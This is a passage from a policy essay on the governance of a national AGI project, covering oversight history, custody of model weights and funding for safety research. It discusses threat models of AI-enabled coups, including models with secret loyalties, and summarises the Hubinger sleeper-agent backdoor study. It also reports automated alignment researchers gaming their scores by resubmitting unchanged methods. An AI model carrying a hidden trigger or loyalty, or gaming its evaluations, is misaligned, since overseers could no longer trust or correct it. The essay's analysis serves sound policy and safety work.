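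A single project would also have no rivals whose tests might find a dangerous ability that its own had missed. The data centres that train frontier models hold weights, algorithms and training data, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes as an "unprecedented concentration of value". If one project held everything, a single insider or successful attack could do more damage.

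A slower, more bureaucratic project would give safety researchers more time with each model, but it might also take hours to approve a shutdown that a company's engineers could order in minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency rules would prevent that delay only if staff felt free to use them.

### The government's safety record

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave "in the hands of oligarchs". *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) responds to such calls by arguing that people have demanded central control in the name of safety during every major technological revolution. Neither point shows how safely a government would run an AGI project, and a government's record with other hazardous work is better evidence.

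The Energy Department owned Rocky Flats, a Colorado factory where contractors made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. In 1989 the FBI raided it to investigate environmental crimes, and the former operator later pleaded guilty. In 1986, a NASA contractor's engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. The contractor's managers withdrew the advice after NASA managers challenged it. NASA launched the shuttle, and all seven people on board died.

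Congress created an independent safety board for nuclear weapons sites in 1988. The Energy Department must let the board's experts in and answer their recommendations, but it doesn't have to accept them. This is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI board with binding powers. She notes that several agencies have official channels for dissent, but fear of retaliation has often kept employees from using them. Some agencies have retaliated even though their rules forbid it.

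She blames mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress for the Manhattan Project's tolerance of risk, including a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. The project's physicists had calculated that this was practically impossible, which weakens the example. Still, a few people made that judgment in secret, on behalf of everyone else.

The US Navy's reactor programme is the best precedent for a single safety standard. One central office controls reactor design and crew training, and by the Navy's account its ships have run on nuclear power since 1955 without a reactor accident. But the Navy's engineers understand how their reactors can fail and can test a design before sending it to sea. AI developers don't yet have comparable knowledge of the systems they train.

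## Who would control the project

A project could follow every safety rule and still do great harm if its leaders used the AI to take power. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed merging, mainly because of this danger. Ordinary decisions about security and efficiency could give a few people most of the power, even if nobody planned a dictatorship.

### How power would concentrate

To keep China from stealing the newest model, managers would let only a small group use it and would classify its capabilities. Most employees, legislators and judges would then have no way to tell whether the group was misusing the model.

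The White House would also be more closely involved in the work. Hadshar and Davidson point out that there is only one president, so officials who had to divide their attention among five developers could give all of it to one. The project would gain the state's money and powers but lose some independence from whoever ran the state.

As the models improved, managers would replace staff with AI. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and legislators got in and voted the decree down the same night. If carrying out an illegal order takes 50 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 8 percent. If AI does most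 of the work and only five people are needed, the chance rises to 77 percent.

Nobody else in the country would have AI comparable to the project's. A competing developer's model could help a newspaper or a court find evidence of wrongdoing by the project, or help a state government defend its computers against the project. Without competitors, these institutions would have to ask the project itself for that help.

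### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy:

- A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The leaders of an AI project build systems with secret loyalties, which pass every test and later act for the people who built them.
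- A few insiders keep superhuman skills in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to themselves, and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

Secret loyalties are especially worrying in a national project because the government would use its models in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. If each model helped build the next, a conspirator might need to plant the loyalty only once. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that planted behaviour can be hard to remove. They trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave 2024, and standard safety training did not stop this. The trigger was much cruder than a loyalty that could guide a coup, but an inspector would not know what to look for, as the experimenters did.

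A coup would still require control of streets and buildings, and armies will probably depend on human soldiers for years. The plotters would also need AI that reliably obeyed them, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee. That offers limited comfort, because a national project would be working hard to solve the problem. An elected leader might not need soldiers if surveillance and persuasion were enough to keep winning elections.

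### Winning abroad and losing at home

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions that motivate a race to AGI. A system that could defeat a nuclear power could also overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the country that built it. American democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of the company, project leader or officials who controlled the system.

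Aschenbrenner hopes that Americans can rely on the "wisdom of the Framers", who divided power between the branches of government. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any such division could contain a power this large. If nothing could contain it, they think the best possible outcome would be an "enlightened despotism". They would want the AI system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Designing such a system would take legal and philosophical work and public debate, and a race leaves little time for them.

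This is a strong argument against anyone who expects a sudden and decisive advantage, but if AI improves gradually, Congress and the courts would have time to respond. Katzke and Futerman also go too far when they write that a project in a race would necessarily work without public input, since a government could keep a model's weights secret and still publish and debate the rules for using it. A supporter of a national project could add that a Chinese victory would be worse, because Americans would have no vote over who controlled the system.

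### Would company executives be more accountable?

If the government left AGI to companies, a few executives might hold the same power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power. By default, the chief executive or the board and largest shareholders would control a private AGI, and they represent a small part of society. A chief executive with such a system might outwit or ignore the board.

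OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board had the legal authority to remove him but could not enforce its decision over the staff's opposition. The employees used their leverage to keep the chief executive, but they could also have used it to force him out, and they would lose it if AI replaced them.

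But a government can monitor a company, and has the force to take it over if it becomes too powerful. Forethought therefore considers a private company the least likely kind of developer to become a de facto world government, and notes that the same limits don't apply to a project the government runs. Companies seem safer if officials would have time to notice a problem and act. If progress were very fast, officials might have to take over a company in a hurry, and Forethought thinks a government project planned in advance would be better.

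It favours shared control by several democratic governments, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so no member could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, with a date for renegotiation, like the early agreements for the satellite organisation Intelsat. The United States would have to give up some control, which a president who wanted to win the race to build AGI would be unlikely to do.

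### What Congress knew about the bomb

The Manhattan Project shows how little oversight Americans accepted during an emergency. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, five men were mainly responsible for broad decisions about uranium from late 1941: the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant.

Officials first paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had voted for the Army's engineers and other purposes. In 1944 they asked congressional leaders for $800 million and for help in hiding it. The money went into the military budget under the heading "expediting production", as the reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for. One senator got a call an hour before the meeting and was told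 not to say where he was going, even to his staff. Another, Elmer Thomas, had never heard of fission, so he could hardly judge whether the project was sensible.

Other legislators heard hints of the Manhattan Project. Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) wrote in a memorandum that officials had mentioned it "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in closed sessions. He added that legislators had also heard a good deal from their constituents, and referred to the 120,000 people involved. An AGI project with 5,000 staff would produce far fewer hints.

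Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who inspected military sites for waste at his own expense, repeatedly asked to see the Manhattan Project's site at Oak Ridge, and officials refused for a long time before they let him in. Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wartime waste, dropped his questions about the project when the secretary of war asked him to. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018) recounts that officials still had to brief Truman on the project after he became president.

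### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress took back some control after the war. In October 1945 the Truman administration backed a War Department plan, the May-Johnson bill, for a powerful atomic commission close to the military. Several senators objected that sending it to the military affairs committee would suggest that atomic energy was only a weapon. Senator Brien McMahon persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee instead, and became its chairman. The resulting Atomic Energy Act gave the programme to a commission of five civilians.

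Congress also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with 18 members from both chambers. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 report, describes it as one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. The committee had sole authority over every bill on nuclear power, civilian or military. By law the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and it could see secret data that other committees couldn't. In 1951 Congress let it veto actions by the commission and the White House, according to Power Magazine.

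The committee was much better informed than the wartime leaders, but it became a promoter of the programme. One scholar credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals. The commission came to use the committee as protection against the White House. Because only the committee had the secret data, other legislators couldn't easily challenge its judgment. The Congressional Research Service says the committee's power came from personalities and circumstances, so copying its legal structure might not work as well.

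Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977 and reassigned its functions (U.S. Congress, 1977). When the 9/11 Commission proposed a similar committee for intelligence in 2004, a Senate aide told Roll Call that it would weaken oversight because "nobody wants to serve on a joint committee" (*Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004). The bills that the House and Senate passed that October did not include the proposed committee.

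### Splitting custody of the weights

Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan that looks nearly strong enough to limit a single project. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. A useful check would therefore have to work before then and be hard to switch off.

The government could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five bodies, such as the project, the Pentagon, a civilian agency, a court and an allied government, so that any three, but no fewer, could unlock the weights together. No single official could then copy or release the model.

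The civilian atomic commission once played a similar role. It held the finished bombs, and in 1948 Truman refused to hand them to the armed forces. Early bombs had removable nuclear cores, which the commission could store separately. In 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine bombs to the Air Force, and by the end of the decade the military held most of the stockpile.

Dividing custody of an AI would be harder. Researchers need the weights every day, and each training run produces new ones. The five bodies would have to approve so many requests that they would probably stop reading them. The key also would not prevent misuse once the model is running, when an operator can give it any instruction it will follow. The bodies could instead approve only a few large steps, such as giving a model to the armed forces or changing the rules it follows.

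### Inspectors and Congress

Inspectors could look for misuse that a key would not prevent. They would need security clearances, records of what people had asked the AI to do, and enough computing power to test it for secret loyalties. They would need protection from the people they inspected. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Super Intelligence Force would be no substitute for independent inspectors, because its leaders report to the president and his chief of staff.

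Inspectors who reported to Congress would be harder to remove, but the president could still limit what legislators learned. For the most sensitive covert operations, the law lets the president inform only eight members of Congress, about as many as knew about the atomic bomb project in 1944. Congress also couldn't give a new committee the veto that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy once had, because the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

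Congress's best remaining power over the project is its control of funding. A project that cost $100 billion a year would need large appropriations, and Congress could make each one conditional on an inspection. That power would shrink if the project could sell its services, which is one reason Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting the project's right to make money. They would also consider banning it from political lobbying, buying advertisements and investing in media companies.

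### Rules for the AI itself

Developers could train the AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gave the order, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. This would restore some of the protection provided by workers who are reluctant to take part in one. Unlike inspectors, the AI would be present whenever someone tried to use it illegally.

Rules about what the AI must refuse would be hard to write, because an official trying to stay in power would describe the task as an emergency measure. A system that refused too readily could also fail its operators in a real attack. The main weakness is that the people who train the AI can retrain it without the rules. For safety tests, developers already keep versions that refuse almost nothing. Forethought expects that a project's governing board would by default decide unclear cases and any changes to the AI's rules, so the rules would bind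 everyone except the board.

Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance because it was a separate company. In a state project, officials would both request such uses and decide whether to allow them. They could make the rules on use harder to change by publishing them and requiring several bodies to approve amendments. Inspectors would have to check that the running model was the version restricted by those rules, and guard the unrestricted versions.

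### A project that only trains base models

Another approach is to limit a central project by law to training each base model, the general system that developers later adapt, and testing it for catastrophic dangers. More than five companies would adapt the models, build products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses. Some countries run their electricity networks in a similar way, with one company owning the high-voltage grid and many others selling the power.

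The project would have advantages over one that shared nothing. It couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or use the profits to influence politics, and several companies would still have the expertise to notice something wrong with its models.

The project would still need to adapt some models for its own research, including agents that improve AI. Those agents might be the most powerful systems in the country, and their operators could misuse them without selling a product. If the companies received each model six months after the project had it, and AI had made research ten times faster, the project would be ahead of them by five years of progress at the old pace.

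Officials could also favour some companies by giving them models earlier or on better terms, and a company that depended on those officials for its next model would hesitate to accuse them of wrongdoing. The law could prevent this by requiring immediate access on equal terms for everyone, but that would spread the newest weights across more than five companies, and the government would again have several sets to guard.

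## Government projects devoted to AI safety

A government worried about AGI could spend money on making AI safe instead of building AGI. Much of that money would go to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A safety project would have no lead to protect and less reason to keep its work secret. But most of the best-known proposals would also have the state build powerful models or decide who may build them.

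### Two proposals from 2023

In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He gave more detail a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Under his plan, the leading AI companies would have to join a public-private venture overseen by officials in the Energy Department or the standards agency NIST. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. The government would build air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. It would let academic researchers study the internal workings of large models on its machines, and would also train models for its own use.

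Hammond would sort research into three tiers. Companies could freely continue to develop products based on existing models. To train a model slightly more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, a company would have to disclose its plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private. The most dangerous work, including the largest training runs, could take place only in the government's secure data centres.

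Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough. GPT-4 had cost at most about $200 million to train, so the state could have trained far larger models than any company could justify commercially and learned what they could do years in advance. He accepted that this might produce a superintelligence, but he preferred to find out under controlled conditions.

That part of the plan would no longer work at the price he proposed. Anthropic alone spent about that much on training models in 2025, so the government would be studying models no stronger than the ones companies already have. His case for public computers holds up better today. Companies have little commercial reason to train a weaker model just because it is easier to understand, and few outside researchers can afford to.

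Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" closer to a pure safety programme. It would gather leading researchers to solve the technical problem of building safe AI before anyone created AGI.

In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a Financial Times essay, the British investor Ian Hogarth (2023) imagined "The Island", a highly secure, air-gapped facility where experts would try to build AGI. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal, and nobody could sell a system outside the Island until it was "provably safe". His precedent was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which governments run together without a profit motive. The Island was a thought experiment, but Hogarth also wanted a practical plan to turn the AI companies into an organisation like CERN.

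The Island would be a single AGI project, so it would have most of the problems of consolidation. It would also have to prove its systems safe before releasing them. Nobody can yet do this for a frontier model, so an Island that kept to the rule would release nothing until alignment research had advanced a long way.

TIME's *Ian Hogarth* recounts that two months after the essay, the British government put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. The taskforce's job of testing models built by others was much more modest than running the Island would have been.

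### A CERN for AI

People who call for a "CERN for AI" want very different things. *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, a forum post, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. The ideas include a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international body that tests models, European computing capacity, and a joint project to build frontier models. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a plan to finance large AI computing centres to CERN.

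The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a think tank, wants the European Union to spend €35 billion over three years on a "CERN for AI", mainly to give researchers as much computing power as the leading companies have. That is about $13 billion a year, slightly more than the low-case AGI project. The core mission of CERN for AI would be trustworthy AI, pursued through several research programmes at once. ICFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes an ARPA-style institution, in which managers fund outside teams and drop those that fail.

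The centre proposed by ICFG is meant to help the EU catch up with foreign developers as well as to work on safety. When ICFG presented the plan, one of its researchers called it perhaps the EU's last chance to catch up. To do so, the centre would have to train its own frontier models, and it would be under pressure to hurry. The forum post argues that such a laboratory would stay two or three generations behind without a pause elsewhere, and argues instead for an inspection agency like the one for nuclear sites.

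Lagging behind the leading AI developers would matter less to a centre that studied their models. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that a body like CERN could broker access to the leading systems and compare their safety in ways no single company could. Its treaty status would also protect it from political pressure better than a national laboratory is protected, which is an advantage given how often the leadership of the American testing centre changed in 2026.

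The companies would still have to agree to give access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries (Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*). A budget and an organisation chart would be only part of such a plan.

### What governments pay for now

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. It later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, and the Canadian and Australian governments. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with cloud computing, advice from the institute's researchers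 and introductions to private investors.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the project's two questions: how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop systems that do. More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied, and the institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, in fields from mathematics to economics. Much of that work is still under way, so it is too early to judge the results. The institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

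ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which pursues something like the proof that Hogarth's Island would require. For example, an AI that proposes how to run a power grid for the next hour would also have to supply a mathematical proof that the chance of a blackout stays below a set limit. A program called a gatekeeper would check the proof and block the plan if the proof fails. The gatekeeper can be simple because checking a proof is easy, even though finding one may take a very capable AI.

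The proof is only as reliable as the mathematical description of the grid. If the description leaves out how people behave in a storm, the guarantee does not cover it. The method therefore suits well-understood machinery much better than a general assistant that talks to millions of people. Early grants went largely to mathematical theory and trial applications, and no general-purpose AI yet works under such a guarantee. ARIA could afford to fund more work, since its yearly budget is due to rise from £184 million to £400 million by 2029/30, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering.

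US government spending on AI safety is hard to total because agencies label the work differently and the Pentagon's share may be partly secret. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year. In 2023 the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe AI systems, funded partly by philanthropy. The White House's July 2025 AI plan called for research on understanding and controlling AI but did not specify any funding.

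The table compares these amounts with the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training models in 2025.

| Programme | Amount | Share of Anthropic's training spending |
|---|---|---|
| US testing centre, one year | $10 million | 0.2% |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million ($36 million) | 0.9% |
| Safeguarded AI, several years | £59 million ($79 million) | 1.9% |
| UK AI Security Institute, one year | £60 million ($80 million) | 2.0% |

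The first round of the Alignment Project costs less than Anthropic pays SpaceX for one day of computing. DSIT, the government department that funds the British institute, plans to cut the institute's budget from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year until 2029/30.

A fairer comparison would use only Anthropic's spending on safety, but developers rarely publish that figure. ICFG's *RAISE the bar* estimates that the industry spends about 2 percent of its research budgets on safety. At that rate, Anthropic would have spent about $80 million, about as much as the British institute. It probably spends more, since Hogarth reports that 42 percent of its team worked on alignment in 2021.

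### Does alignment suit a crash programme?

The Manhattan Project could test its work by exploding a bomb, but alignment research has no comparable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the British institute, contrasts alignment with research on making AI more capable, where developers can train a model, score it, adjust the training and repeat. Nobody can safely release a superintelligence to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. Experts may disagree about that judgment, or they may all be wrong in the same way.

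More evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a project runs ten tests, each with a 10 percent chance of passing a model that is secretly dangerous. The chance that the model passes all ten is one in ten billion if the errors are independent, but still about 10 percent if the tests all share one blind spot. A director under deadline pressure could easily report the first figure when the second was more accurate.

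A crash programme would also need experts. By Hogarth's count, the main AGI companies together employed fewer than 100 alignment researchers in 2021. The field has grown since, but it still has a small "surface area", Levin and Maas's term for how many people can usefully work on a problem at once. ICFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* warns that a public project could fail to attract enough talent, and suggests hiring a few well-known scientists to draw in the rest. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, a forum proposal, instead suggests offering hundreds or thousands of staff pay and computers that match the companies', partly to draw people away from work on more capable AI.

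The British competition gives a rough idea of how much money the field could absorb. The 60 grants averaged about £450,000, so funding all 101 shortlisted proposals would have cost about £45 million. A larger fund would attract more ambitious applications, but £45 million is far less than billions.

Safety researchers also need access to advanced models. Developers keep their most capable systems private, along with versions that have had no safety training. Outside researchers mostly study smaller open models, and their findings may not hold for larger ones. A government could require access by law or as a condition of contracts, which might help safety research more than another large grant programme.

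### Can computing power replace the experts?

Anthropic has tested whether AI can do some of the work of scarce safety experts. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of its Claude model looked for better ways for a weak AI to train a stronger one. The weak model stood in for humans who will one day have to supervise AI smarter than they are. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. The copies closed 97 percent, for about $18,000. However, when Anthropic tried the copies' best method on one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

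In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which they gave Claude ten known faults to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results. The copies repeated this for up to 48 hours.

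Each method had to improve results on three to five public tests at once. Its score was the geometric mean of the share of each gap that it closed, which lowers the score of a method that does poorly on one test. Closing 80 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third gives an average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. The experimenters rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each fault, they also withheld one test from Claude.

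The leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though these were still far smaller than frontier systems.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave each up to eight hours. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting Claude from a human idea didn't improve its results. Excluding the chips, Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so five copies working for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000.

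Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with an average of 20 percent for six people. The comparison favours Claude, which could learn from about 150 scored attempts at each fault, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. Claude's best method was only about 20 percent better than the best human one.

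In another trial, a weaker Claude model spent 60 hours choosing training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on those examples closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The 65 percent figure probably overstates how well the method works, because it came from the same automated audit on which the weaker model had been trying to improve scores.

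Chen and colleagues found that automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about honest errors. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, so a thousand studies that agree could provide little more evidence than a single study.

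The experiments suggest that computing power can replace experts in searching for fixes once there is a good measure of the fault. It can't yet replace them in deciding what to measure or noticing a fault that has no test. For this reason, Anthropic expects evaluation to become the bottleneck. A small grant could pay for the automated search. A government with a large budget would get more by spending it on better tests, people to check the results, and access to frontier models.

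### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some critics object that safety work also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences, partly as a contribution to safety. OpenAI later used the technique to turn its language models into ChatGPT, which set off much of the present race.

The April study has the same problem. It measured success by how well the strong model performed on chat, mathematics and coding, so any developer short of good training data would want a method that succeeded by this measure. The UK government advertises this effect in its announcement of the Alignment Project, which says that solving alignment would remove a lack of trust, one of the largest barriers to AI adoption.

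Companies already spend so much on capabilities that a £27 million safety fund can hardly speed up their progress. A programme costing billions might, especially if it solved a problem that was holding back a product. Officials could reduce this effect by funding work that customers wouldn't notice, such as detecting models that behave well only during tests. Public money would also add the most there, because companies have the least reason to fund that work themselves. Officials could largely leave companies to fix flattery and false answers, which annoy paying users.

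The objection applies most strongly to Hammond's plan, because the government itself would train models stronger than any on the market. Research on stopping a system that attempts something dangerous has a different side effect, because a developer with better controls might deploy a model it would otherwise have judged too untrustworthy to use.

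## Distributed and ARPA-style alternatives

Britain's ARIA, which funds Safeguarded AI, borrowed its way of working from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The United States founded DARPA, then called ARPA, in 1958 in response to Sputnik. About 100 programme managers pay outside teams to work on roughly 250 programmes, and the agency has no laboratories of its own. Its budget is around $4 billion a year.

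DARPA's programmes average $16 million a year each. A 100-day training run on a one-gigawatt site costs about $2.3 billion, more than half of DARPA's budget, so the agency couldn't develop frontier models this way. It can, however, pay many teams to try approaches that companies neglect.

### How an ARPA programme runs

A DARPA programme starts with a question that one manager wants answered. Managers come from universities, companies or the armed forces and usually stay three to five years, so they have little time and no career at the agency to protect. To get money, a manager has to answer a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s. They include what the programme is trying to do (in plain language), what is new about the approach, what it will cost, and which midterm and final tests would show success.

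The manager then publishes a call for proposals and picks several teams with different methods. Their contracts run in phases, often of a year or 18 months, and each phase has a target. The manager can cut the funding of a team that misses its target and give the money to one that is doing better. The programme ends if every method fails, but if one works, the manager looks for an armed service, another agency or a company to take it over.

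A team can also meet the target without solving the problem. In 1971 ARPA asked for a program that could understand speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and an error rate below 10 percent. A system at Carnegie Mellon University did so in 1976, but it was very slow and handled only sentences that followed a fixed grammar. ARPA didn't fund the next stage.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2023 DARPA launched a contest to test whether AI could find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Hospitals, banks and water systems rely on a lot of free code that volunteers maintain, and nobody has time to check it all.

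DARPA first gave seven small companies $1 million each so that they could afford to compete in its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in widely used programs. A team's system earned points for making a program fail, which proved that a flaw was real, and for repairing the flaw without breaking the rest of the program.

About 40 teams entered the semi-final in August 2024. Together their systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. Seven teams advanced and received $2 million each, and the others received no further money. In the final a year later, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A team led from Georgia Tech won the final and received $4 million.

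The two rounds used different tests, so the numbers don't measure progress exactly, and planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that experts have missed for years. The finalists also found 18 real flaws, which is better evidence.

The rules required the finalists to publish their systems, so any software maintainer could use them. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, offered another $1.4 million to teams that got their tools into software used by critical infrastructure. The prizes and starting grants totaled $29.5 million, excluding the cost of running the contest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their models, so the public did not pay to train the frontier models that the systems relied on.

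### Prizes and focused research organisations

The sponsor of a prize pays only for success and doesn't have to guess who will succeed. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant went just over seven miles. The next year it offered $2 million, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning Stanford team, later started Google's self-driving car project.

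Entrants in prize competitions usually pay their own costs, which favours teams with rich sponsors. A prize for AGI would add little, because the market already offers far more than any government would and there is no agreed test for it. A prize could do more for a narrower result that judges can check, such as a way to detect models that hide dangerous abilities.

Focused research organisations take on work that is too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. Samuel Rodriques and Adam Marblestone proposed them in 2020. Each is a nonprofit start-up with one technical goal, a full-time team of perhaps a few dozen people, a fixed life of roughly five years and a total budget usually in the tens of millions of dollars. A DARPA manager funds several teams, but a focused research organisation has only one, which can spend years on data or software that would bring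 a professor few publications.

The Lean FRO, founded in 2023, improves Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that computers can check. Philanthropists provided most of its funding. Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, a system that helped solve problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad at silver-medal level. A small team had built something that a frontier developer needed and academics could also use. In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) proposed funding independent teams in a similar way, at $10 million to $50 million a year each.

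### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers, data and models that their universities can't afford. Researchers apply with a project, and those accepted get time on a public supercomputer or credits from a company. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The NSF instead launched a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the pilot was due to expire two years later, according to Government Executive (2026).

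The pilot survived, and the NSF says it has supported more than 800 research projects, with over 25 private partners. On 1 September 2026 the foundation moved to make the pilot last by setting up an operations centre. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with a partner in Texas for $35 million over five years. The centre will build one national portal, coordinate the organisations that lend machines, and train users.

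The $35 million doesn't pay for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. It comes to $7 million a year, or about $8,000 for each of the roughly 900 research teams and educators the pilot has served. They still depend on computers that other people buy. In August, the NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs, according to its publicity.

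Progress has been slow. On 2 September 2025, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run the centre, and choosing an operator took a year. At the recent rate of growth, the capacity of the largest AI data centre would have more than doubled in that time. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish the resource in law. Without such a law, a later administration could close it fairly easily.

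Companies can provide more computing power than such programmes do. NVIDIA has promised $250 million of it over five years for British research, about seven times what the American operations centre will receive over five years. However, NVIDIA chose the subject, which is the safety and security of AI agents. The research includes work at university-led laboratories in Oxford and London.

### The House committees' open-weight plan

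Governments can also help pay for models that anyone can download. In 2025 the NSF and Nvidia together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, to build open models for science. In November 2026 two U.S. House committees asked for a more ambitious project, an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies use Chinese models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere built a coding model for its Cursor platform on a model from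 the Chinese developer Moonshot. It has since told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The committees also relied on usage figures. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models, went to open-weight models, and most of those were Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The committees think the OpenRouter figure may greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because companies can run open models on their own machines without leaving billing records.

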